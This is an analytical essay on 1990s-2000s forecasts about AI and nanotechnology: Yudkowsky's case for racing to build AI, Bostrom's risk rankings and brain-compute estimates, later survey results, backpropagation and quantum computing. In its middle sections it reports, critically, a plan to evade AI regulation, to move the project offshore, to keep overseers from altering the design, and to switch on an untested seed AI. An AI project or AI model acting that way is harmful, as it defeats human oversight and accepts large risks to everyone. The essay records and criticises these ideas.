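People in Drexler's circle commonly believed that nobody could stop nanotechnology. The 1991 book *Unbounding the Future* argues that a competitive world will almost surely develop any fairly cheap technology with enormous commercial, medical and military uses, and concludes that nanotechnology "seems inevitable". Yudkowsky went further, telling the list in October 1999 that nanotechnology and AI would both keep getting easier until a single person could build either one.

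### Gambling on the AI

Other subscribers pointed out that a superintelligence might kill everyone too. In March 1999 Yudkowsky had given humanity no more than a 30 percent chance of survival. He expected a nanotechnology war before 2015 and thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humans. A subscriber called den Otter replied that Yudkowsky was worried about the wrong thing. Nanotechnology was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", he argued, while a superintelligence would have everyone completely at its mercy. Den Otter proposed moving into space, perhaps to Mars, and delaying the singularity until he could become superintelligent himself.

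Yudkowsky dismissed the Mars colony, putting its chances at effectively zero. On the main point, he answered that a superintelligence might turn out to be benevolent, whereas there was no chance of "the goo deciding not to eat you". He wrote that people would do best to create an AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. Den Otter's plan was selfish and impractical, but his view of which technology was the greater threat was much closer to Yudkowsky's later view than Yudkowsky's own position was at the time.

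That October another subscriber, Xiaoguang Li, summarised the race argument. Li wrote that one reason not to wait for uploads was that a superintelligence that began as a human would be no more trustworthy than one people had designed from scratch. Yudkowsky replied, "So far, so good." Li then objected that humanity would very probably matter less to a superintelligence than a virus particle does to a person. Yudkowsky said he didn't know, but put the probability between 10 and 60 percent. It is unclear whether he meant the chance of surviving or the chance of being brushed aside, but on either reading he was recommending a technology that he thought had at least a one in ten chance of ending humanity.

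This was a consistent position, as a little algebra shows. Let *r* be the chance that superintelligence arrives before assemblers, *p* the chance that humanity survives if it does, and *q* the chance that humanity survives if assemblers come first. The overall chance of survival is

*r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*.

If assemblers mean near-certain death, *q* is about zero and only *r* × *p* matters. In an invented example, AI developed without hurry has a 20 percent chance of coming first and humanity has a 30 percent chance of surviving it, so the overall chance of survival is 6 percent. A rushed project raises the chance of AI coming first to 50 percent, but its carelessness lowers the chance of surviving the AI to 20 percent. The overall chance of survival still rises to 10 percent, so rushing is the better choice.

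If assemblers are still a very long way off, AI arrives first whatever anyone does, so *r* is 1 in both cases and the overall chance of survival is *p*. That chance is 30 percent if developers are patient and 20 percent if they hurry. The carelessness that was worth accepting in a race now reduces humanity's chance of survival by a third.

Yudkowsky would probably have denied that hurrying reduced *p* by much. In January 1999, when he was 19, a correspondent wanted to be sure that the AI would still turn out sane if Yudkowsky were hit by a truck halfway through the project. Yudkowsky answered that sanity was mostly a matter of "not doing stupid things", and that he had already written down most of the major precautions. He was in a hurry because Zyvex, a company trying to build assemblers, "won't wait". In his reply to Li, he added that if benevolent superintelligences were possible at all,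 it would be because nothing stood in their way, not because of heroic human efforts.

### What the plan recommended

The *Plan* shows how far Yudkowsky was prepared to follow the argument. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which the AI is almost ready to run and the institute's board loses its nerve. The board might meddle with the design and demand rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he considered unworkable, or stop AI research altogether and concentrate on uploading. He listed "not meddling with the seed AI" among the risks that a mature board had to accept. To protect the engineers, he wanted contracts that would let them leave with the code and start again elsewhere.

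He treated governments in the same way. He thought supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI development and, if those attempts succeeded, evade the regulations, moving the project to Australia or China if necessary. He also thought it might be best if the singularity never became a public issue. These proposals are alarming to read now, but they follow from his premises, because if everyone would otherwise be dead by about 2015, a five-year regulatory delay would threaten human survival.

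Section 3.5.3 covers what to do if nanotechnology arrived before AI. The first priority would be space stations, designed as far as possible in advance, where some humans could live and reproduce out of the line of fire. Yudkowsky also considered attaching tiny devices to neurons to make someone smart enough to save the situation, but noted that weapons would be easier to make than machines that could work safely inside a body. In case nuclear war came first, he suggested storing AI research in Australia for the survivors.

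He thought the most effective measure was a "brute-force" seed AI, which programmers would design beforehand and leave switched off until assemblers could build computers powerful enough for it. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities, much as chess computers do. The plan therefore meant turning on an AI that nobody had been able to test, on hardware vastly more powerful than any before it, in the emergency that left the least time to check anything.

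### Bostrom's version, and Joy's opposite conclusion

Bostrom gave a more careful argument for the same order. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) listed the ways intelligent life might go extinct in a sudden disaster, roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, and a nanotechnology accident sixth. Bostrom thought destructive self-copying robots would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against them, which would leave the world vulnerable for a time. They would also be hard to regulate because, unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare isotopes or large factories.

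Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently ban a profitable technology, but thought people could influence which technologies came first. He used the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He put superintelligence in the second group because he thought it could advise on policy and would speed up nanotechnology enough to shorten the vulnerable period before defences were ready. He thought developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless it was important for the first superintelligence to be an upload.

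This reasoning includes no date, so the missed forecasts do not refute it. Bostrom also allowed for protection without a superintelligence, through a coalition of states that would restrict assemblers until defences existed and use force against a country that refused to join. His argument is weakest on the risk from superintelligence itself, which he said "we will have to face at some point no matter what". That is a reason to hurry only if the risk stays the same however long people prepare for it. If another twenty years of research would make a superintelligence safer, building it early would mean accepting a greater risk, which Bostrom left out of the comparison.

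Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel also came to see AI as a protector. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that there was a "moral imperative" to continue research because so much suffering remained. He calculated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so most of it would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. Ordinary computer chips can satisfy this forecast without assemblers, because it is only about size. By 2006 he was arguing that friendly AI could defend people against self-copying nanorobots. Goertzel later proposed an "AGI Nanny", an artificial general intelligence that would look after humanity while people developed dangerous technologies such as nanotechnology.

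Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, shared many of the same fears but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which *Wired* published in April 2000, Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were uniquely dangerous because their products could copy themselves and small groups could use these technologies without rare materials or large facilities. He counted intelligent robots among the dangers, so instead of recommending them as a solution, he proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous lines of research. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

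Joy and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether anyone could stop development. "We can't slow down," Yudkowsky had told Li six months earlier, because profit, idealism and general technical progress were all driving it forward. The history of biological weapons gives him some support, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against them but secretly ran an enormous programme. But companies and governments mostly did not pursue assemblers, even without a treaty, which suggests there was little of the pressure that supposedly made nanotechnology unstoppable.

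### How the rankings changed

In July 2008 Bostrom's institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal questionnaire that they had circulated there. Participants, who were mainly academics, gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

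| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 19 percent. Nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI tied as the most likely causes, and respondents thought nanotechnology more likely than AI to cause a disaster that left survivors. They considered a nanotechnology accident a tenth as likely as nanotechnology weapons to cause extinction, so grey goo was already a minor worry among people who studied these risks.

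The numbers deserve little weight as probabilities. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people replied, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The median chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons was higher than the median for all wars combined, which is odd, although terrorists could in principle use such weapons outside a war. The survey does record the opinions of the people who chose to attend this conference. Eight years after the *Plan*, they still ranked a weapon that did not yet exist above nuclear war and engineered disease as a threat to human survival.

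Later assessments of existential risk gave nanotechnology less attention. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same Oxford institute, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. He discussed nanotechnology briefly and gave it no separate figure. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, roughly half of them specialists and half forecasters with strong records. It included separate questions on extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, but not from nanotechnology. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster put it at about 0.4 percent.

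Over twenty years, nanotechnology fell from the top of Bostrom's list to a place among the miscellaneous risks, while AI rose from fourth to first. This was probably because people stopped expecting molecular assemblers to arrive soon and could see AI improving. Nobody had shown that assemblers would be harmless if they existed.

### What the mistake cost

The predicted date was wrong, and so was the claim about which technology would come first. By December 2026 AI was writing software and proving theorems, while even the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4* had moved its estimate for early nanomachinery to "2030 or even 2040". The claims that misuse of nanotechnology would be catastrophic and that only a superintelligence could prevent it remain untested, because that situation has never arisen.

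The order in which the two technologies would arrive mattered most for deciding what to do. If assemblers were going to arrive ten years before AI, building AI quickly looked like a way to protect people from nanotechnology. But the same policy made no sense if AI was going to arrive long before assemblers, because it left less time to make AI safe and didn't protect against any other danger.

In practice the damage was probably small. Yudkowsky thought he needed about $100,000 to get started, and $300,000 in reserve to be sure of lasting three years, too little to speed up a worldwide field by much. According to Garfinkel, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute, which at first set out to build an AI itself. Garfinkel's impression is that the technical work from those years has had no clear use in later AI development.

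The consequences would have been far worse if the project had worked. In 2001 Yudkowsky's best guess was that his team's AI would surpass humans in about 2008 or 2010. If it had, a handful of programmers would have released a superintelligence to get ahead of a technology that still doesn't exist more than sixteen years later. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky believed by 2022 that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, was virtually certain to kill everyone. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, discusses nanotechnology, the danger AI was supposed to save people from, as something that a smarter-than-human AI might develop.

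Yudkowsky could fairly say that the *Plan* was preparation for a bad case, not a prediction of one. He wrote that it was "equally possible" that AI and nanotechnology would both develop at a more relaxed pace, and said he would be overjoyed to have until 2020. But his plan meant accepting a substantial chance of being killed by the AI, which made sense only if the bad case was very likely. His own rules also advised against planning this way when small changes in the assumptions would change the advice. A shift of ten years was enough to reverse the order of AI and nanotechnology, and the five researchers in *Wired* had disagreed by twenty-five years.

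Yudkowsky abandoned the plan, but it is unclear when he abandoned the reasoning behind it. A note added after July 2000 calls much of the document obsolete because a small private team might be able to build the AI with fewer resources, but it keeps the original strategy as "a valid fallback plan". Later, on his personal website, he described everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". Garfinkel could not establish when Yudkowsky stopped expecting imminent nanotechnology, and found that Yudkowsky's published accounts of his early mistakes focus instead on his failure to see how hard it would be to make an AI safe. Yudkowsky was probably right that this mistake was worse, because even if assemblers really had been due in 2010, a rushed superintelligence could have killed everyone before they arrived.

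## Whether AI would need new hardware or a model of the brain

Yudkowsky expected AI in about 2020 if nobody hurried. Others in his circle tried to calculate a date by estimating how much computing a human brain does and when computers would match it. Their arithmetic has held up fairly well, but they were less successful at predicting where the computing power would come from or how anyone would find the right software.

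Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) set out one of the most detailed of these calculations, and he added postscripts to it until 2008. He made a case that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. In the last postscript, he wrote that one could also make a case against this, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent.

### How much computing a brain does

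Bostrom counted signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and each has about 5,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. He assumed that each synapse carries about 100 signals a second and that each signal contains 5 bits of information. Counting one operation for each bit gives

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Bostrom wrote this as 10¹⁷ and treated it as close to an upper limit. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together to overcome the brain's background noise, so a program might replace each group with something much simpler.

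For the lower end of his range, he used a figure from Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take 10¹⁴.

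The weak step in Moravec's estimate is scaling by size. He also gave neuron counts of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, which would have produced an estimate of 10¹². In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled that he had once scaled by neuron count and got 10¹³. He found some support for the higher, size-based figure in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power he attributed to a brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent way to measure how much Kasparov applied, so the comparison is weak evidence for his figure.

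In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil estimated that the whole brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 1,000 connections for each neuron and 200 calculations a second for each connection. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he used 10¹⁶ calculations a second for a program that reproduced what each region of the brain does, and 10¹⁹ for one that simulated every neuron in detail.

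The estimates therefore ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹, a 100,000-fold difference. This matters less than it seems, because computing power that doubles every year grows 100,000-fold in about 17 years.

### When computers reached those speeds

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom extrapolated from it using Moore's law, by which he meant that computer speed doubles every 12 to 18 months. Reaching 10¹⁴ would take

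log₂(10¹⁴ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹²)) ≈ 6.1 doublings,

or between six and nine years. Bostrom gave the dates as 2004 to 2008. Reaching 2.5 × 10¹⁷ would take 17.3 doublings, which leads to 2015 at the faster pace and 2024 at the slower one. Those are the dates in his paper, so he seems to have used the unrounded figure.

| Forecaster | Operations a second | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, lower estimate | 10¹⁴ | Best supercomputer, 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
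| Bostrom, upper estimate | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | Best supercomputer, 2015 to 2024 | 2020 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Best supercomputer, by 2010 | 2013 |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | Home computers, before 2030 | 2025, with a gaming graphics card |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 of hardware, around 2023 | Missed |

Both of Bostrom's forecasts were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, as he noted in a postscript. Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, and Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. From 1997 to Fugaku, the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 15 months, the middle of his range.

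He was also somewhat lucky. Bostrom had warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012, and his whole second range falls after that. Bostrom (2000) repeated the exercise in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* and predicted that a supercomputer would reach 10¹⁷ before 2019. He started from IBM's promise of more than 10¹⁵ by about 2005 and assumed a doubling every two years. In October 2005, Blue Gene/L had only about a quarter of the promised speed, but later machines improved faster than he had assumed, so the two errors cancelled out.

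The forecasts about cheap computers did worse. Moravec's forecast has come true if a graphics card's simple arithmetic counts, since Nvidia released a $2,000 card in 2025 that does about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Kurzweil's forecast of a $1,000 computer with the brain's computing power was at least tens of times too optimistic. He thought computing per dollar was already doubling every year and would speed up. According to the research group Epoch AI, which tracks such figures in *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled only every 1.7 years since 2023. Supercomputers kept to Bostrom's schedule partly because governments paid more for them. Fugaku cost about a billion dollars, while the most expensive machine he mentioned in 1997 cost $94 million.

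### What was supposed to replace silicon

Bostrom expected the silicon technology of the time to reach its physical limit in about 2007. He listed several techniques engineers were already working on that could let growth continue, including making finer patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, building chips in layers, and linking many processors together. He mentioned molecular nanotechnology and "maybe quantum computing" only in a note about the longer term.

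Others described a much stronger dependence on new hardware. Kurzweil wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would take over. *Transcending Moore's Law with Molecular Electronics* (2004) predicted that within 25 years silicon transistors would be "as obsolete as the vacuum tube". In 2000 MIT's magazine *Technology Review* devoted an issue to computing beyond silicon. MC Press Online's *What's Next?* lists the candidates as molecular, DNA, biological and quantum computing.

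Moravec disagreed. He thought molecular and quantum computers would matter eventually, but that humanlike robots would probably arrive without them. He pointed out that engineers had written many articles in the mid-1970s warning that chips were near their limits, and that progress had then sped up. Solutions had been waiting in laboratories until manufacturers needed them enough to pay for their development. His argument was a better guide than most of the period's lists of exotic devices, although he also wrongly expected components that exploit the interference of electron waves to start taking over ordinary chips within about a decade.

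In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks declared the law over after fifty years, which roughly agrees with Kurzweil's date. But no new kind of device replaced silicon. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that all the leading AI products run on specialised silicon chips, and that Nvidia's are descended from graphics chips. A graphics chip performs the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which suits AI because most of its computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. The forecast about obsolete transistors has until 2029 to come true, but that would now require extraordinary changes within three years.

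### Where the computing power came from

Epoch AI estimates that, for the largest AI models since 2018, the speed of each chip rose by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69, and the length of training by 1.53. On these estimates, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and using more chips for longer accounts for the rest. The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply.

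Since 2020, the computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold each year and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. Developers therefore got only about 1.4 times more computing per dollar each year, and most of the growth came from higher spending. Bostrom had expected budgets to matter less. He wrote that, given what the best machines already cost, even massive extra funding would buy only a very modest increase in computing power in the short term. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

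Moravec also underestimated what people would pay. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to develop one artificial human when millions of natural ones were available, and concluded that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. Yet the same paper described how an expensive computer could be worthwhile. Big computers at a factory would learn from large collections of data, and the factory would copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper robots. Companies now train AI models similarly, and can spread the cost over millions of users.

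The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so the site does about 1.5 × 10²¹. That is 15,000 times Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ and 150 times Kurzweil's figure for simulating every neuron in detail.

AI developers usually count the total number of operations in training, whereas Bostrom and Moravec estimated a processing speed. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data to exceed 10²⁶ operations, and estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, up from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for GPT-1 in 2018.

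A brain can be put on the same scale. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain working at Bostrom's unrounded rate would perform

2.5 × 10¹⁷ × 6.3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

by the age of twenty. This is close to what developers now use to train a leading model. It may be a coincidence, since a brain and a chip do very different things in one operation, but the comparison suits Bostrom's picture of an AI that would start like an infant and learn from experience. At Moravec's rate, the total would be only 6 × 10²², which OpenAI exceeded with GPT-3 in 2020 without producing anything close to an educated adult. Moravec's number was probably too low as a guide to how much computing it takes to train a mind.

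Better algorithms contributed too. OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. He attributed many recent gains to algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Because he said only "most", the strongest models may have used more, as a reader pointed out in reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Even so, Anthropic was improving on the best models of 2025 with at most a fifth of the computing used to train Grok 4.

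### Learning from the brain

Fast computers are useless without software, and Bostrom looked to neuroscience for it. He doubted that people could build a mind by typing in facts and rules, which the CYC project had been doing for over a decade. He preferred a machine that would learn as a child does. It would need sensory input, which cameras and microphones could already supply, plus a suitable initial structure and the right learning rules. Researchers would get the structure and learning rules by studying the brain.

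Bostrom argued that neuroscientists might not need to learn very much about the brain. In one experiment on newborn ferrets, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, which became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one area of the cortex can learn another's job, evolution probably hasn't given each area its own intricate program, and two or three general learning rules might explain most of what the brain does. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in fifteen years, by 2012.

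Kurzweil also thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain's design, starting with thin slices of frozen brain. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he predicted that computers would use models "which we will devise largely by understanding how the brain works".

Bostrom considered backpropagation, the method that now trains nearly all advanced AI. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand artificial neurons but "doesn't scale well".

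An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, puts the total through a simple function and passes it on. During training, the computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct answer and measures the error, *E*. Backpropagation then uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards through the layers and find how much *E* would change if each weight, *w*, changed slightly. The computer adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

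new *w* = old *w* − step size × ∂*E*/∂*w*.

It then repeats this for a vast number of examples. The method's great advantage is that it handles all the weights at once. Testing a billion weights one at a time would mean running the network a billion times for each example. Backpropagation gets the same information from one backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network forwards.

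### Why backpropagation scaled

Bostrom had good reasons for doubt in 1997. As the error signal travels back through the layers, each layer multiplies it by another factor, and the units then in common use tended to shrink it to a quarter or less each time. After ten layers that leaves

(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000001

of the original signal, so the early layers hardly learned anything. Researchers later switched to units that could pass the signal back at full strength, chose the starting weights more carefully, and added shortcuts that let the signal skip layers.

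The amount of computation was also less of an obstacle than it had seemed. The work for each training example grows only in proportion to the number of weights, and graphics chips can do much of it in parallel. Larger networks learned more from each example than smaller ones, which nobody could have seen in networks of a few thousand neurons.

Bostrom's other objection was that backpropagation needs a detailed correction for every output, and he couldn't see where those corrections would come from outside a few specialised tasks. Language models get them from ordinary text. The network assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the actual next word shows whether each probability should have been higher or lower. A trillion words supply about a trillion corrections, and nobody has to label the text.

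The turning point came in 2012, the year by which Bostrom had guessed the necessary neuroscience would be ready. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used backpropagation to train a network of 650,000 neurons to recognise photographs, and won that year's ImageNet competition by a wide margin. They used two graphics cards made for computer games, which together did about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, twice as many as the fastest supercomputer of 1997.

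This also supports Bostrom and Moravec's belief that slow computers explained much of AI's early failure. Moravec calculated that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because researchers moved to cheaper machines as fast as computing prices fell. Backpropagation was already well known in the 1980s, but a lack of computing power and data did much to hold it back.

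Modern AI did borrow from the brain, since artificial neurons are a crude simplification of real ones. Bostrom was also right to expect general learning systems to beat hand-written rules. Developers now use much the same kind of network for text, images and sound, as the ferret experiment suggested might be possible. But the learning rule, backpropagation, didn't come from neuroscience. Bostrom himself called it biologically unrealistic, and neuroscientists still disagree about what the cortex does instead. In 2000 he allowed that there might be faster routes to AI that nobody had thought of yet, but the route that worked was one he had already considered and set aside.

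### What researchers expected to matter

Bostrom was hardly alone in looking to the study of minds and brains. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They contacted 549 people and got 170 replies. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked, and these are some of the results:

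| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine many mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods nobody knew of yet | 32.5% |
| Whole-brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| No method will ever work | 17.8% |

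Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets together produced the AI of 2026, but each was chosen by fewer than 40 percent of respondents, even though the survey began just after the ImageNet result. Cognitive science was the most common choice. The survey can't be fully scored yet because AI has not clearly reached the level specified in the question. When Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees.

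The four groups of respondents differed significantly only on whole-brain emulation. Of the 72 respondents from two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 percent chose it, compared with none of the 29 from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Both conferences took place at Bostrom's university, and he and Müller had organised one and hosted the other. By this count, the Oxford group cast about two thirds of the votes for emulation. Confidence in emulation was therefore concentrated among people close to the circle that had been discussing it since the 1990s.

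AI researchers in general were more doubtful about neuroscience. Müller and Bostrom also published results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 89 people answered a question about when scientists would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Only 16 said scientists already did or would within ten years, while 45 said it would take a century or more, or would never happen. On another question, 100 of 123 thought machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than fifty years away or impossible. The poll doesn't show how many respondents linked the two questions, but anyone who believed AI had to wait for neuroscience would have been too pessimistic about AI for the same reason that Bostrom was too optimistic about 2012.

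Bostrom's hardware estimates aged better than his account of the software because they assumed less. For his dates to come true, computing power had to keep doubling, whether through nanotubes, more silicon or more money. His guess about the software named the field that would supply it, but the software came from a different field.

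## Quantum computing as a route to machine intelligence

Quantum computing played only a small part in Bostrom's forecasts, but other writers expected more of it. They claimed that quantum computers would supply the computing power for superintelligence, that these computers would help machines learn faster, and that minds depend on quantum effects that ordinary computers lack.

The claim about raw power had few committed supporters among the early forecasters. Grabowska and Gunia (2024) reviewed the literature and found versions of it in several works from 2013 onwards. Their review makes the forecasts look stronger than they were. They write that Bostrom "linked" superintelligence to quantum technology in 1998, but he wrote only "maybe quantum computing", in a note. They also include Goertzel, who in 2013 named quantum computing as one of various technologies that the singularity would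 involve.

The claim about learning came mostly from physicists and computer scientists. Spiropulu and Neven advocate it in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), which predicts that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the time the field is 100 years old, in 2056 if counted from the Dartmouth workshop that launched it. Hartmut Neven runs Google's quantum computing laboratory, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

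The best-known supporter of the claim about minds is the Oxford mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. The philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, went further than most. He argued that digital computers would never be conscious in any interesting way, and would never efficiently perform real-world tasks that require a mind to bind separate perceptions into one experience. But Bostrom thought it implausible that the brain uses quantum effects for high-level thinking, and assumed throughout his 1998 paper that it doesn't.

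### What a quantum computer speeds up

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. Fully describing *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, which is about a trillion for forty qubits. This is where people get the idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once.

Getting the answer out is difficult. Measuring 40 qubits gives only 40 ordinary bits, and the result is random, though outcomes with larger amplitudes are more likely. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up before measurement. Researchers know how to do this for only some problems. The clearest cases are simulating molecules and other quantum systems, and finding the factors of large numbers, which would break much of the encryption used on the internet. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that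 factoring a 2,048-bit number would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a large quantum computer a few hours.

For searching through possibilities that have no helpful structure, the best method is an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. It starts with *N* items that all have the same small amplitude, 1/√*N*. Each step flips the sign of the wanted item's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which raises the wanted one by roughly 2/√*N*. It takes about

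(π/4) × √*N* steps

for that amplitude to get close to 1. Running the algorithm for longer makes it shrink again. *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* proves that no quantum method can do this kind of search in fewer steps.

With a trillion items, √*N* is a million, so Grover's algorithm needs about 785,000 steps. An ordinary computer checking the items one by one would need half a trillion steps on average and up to a trillion. If both machines took a billionth of a second per step, the ordinary search would take 500 seconds on average and up to 1,000, while the quantum search would take less than a thousandth of a second. But if each quantum step took a million times longer, the quantum search would take about 785 seconds and would usually be slower than the ordinary one.

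A factor of a million understates how much slower a quantum computer would be. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), Hoefler, Häner and Troyer compared a single AI chip with a hypothetical future quantum computer that had 10,000 error-corrected (logical) qubits and could perform an operation on all of them every 10 microseconds. The AI chip would still perform more than 10¹⁰ times as many operations a second. With that gap, Grover's algorithm would break even only when searching about 6 × 10¹⁹ items.

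Dividing a search among many machines reduces the advantage of quantum computers. A hundred ordinary computers finish a hundred times faster than one, but a hundred quantum computers finish only ten times faster than one. Each quantum computer has a hundredth of the items to search, and its search time is proportional to the square root of the number of items.

Hoefler and colleagues also calculated how simple each check would have to be for the quantum computer to catch up within about two weeks. With a quadratic speedup, like Grover's, a task that needs *X*² checks on an ordinary machine needs *X* on a quantum one. Cubic and quartic speedups reduce *X*³ and *X*⁴ checks to *X*.

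| Speedup | Most 16-bit arithmetic operations per check | Most simple logical operations per check |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.2 | 68 |
| Cubic | 45,800 | 12.5 million |
| Quartic | 2.8 million | 712 million |

With a quadratic speedup, there isn't time for even one multiplication per check. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) had reached a similar conclusion, though it acknowledged that much better error correction could change that.

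These results rule out much of what people hoped quantum computers would do for AI, since many proposals offered only a quadratic speedup. In any case, training a neural network isn't a blind search, because backpropagation guides it.

Quantum speedups greater than quadratic are rarer than quadratic ones. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the main problems for which there is good evidence of such a speedup. Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues warn that people who start with an important practical problem and then look for a quantum algorithm seldom succeed, because most such problems lack the mathematical structure that the algorithms exploit. The compendium has chapters on simulation, optimisation and linear algebra, but none on training neural networks.

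### The algorithm for linear equations

The strongest case for quantum machine learning came from linear algebra. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for solving a system of linear equations,

*Ax* = *b*,

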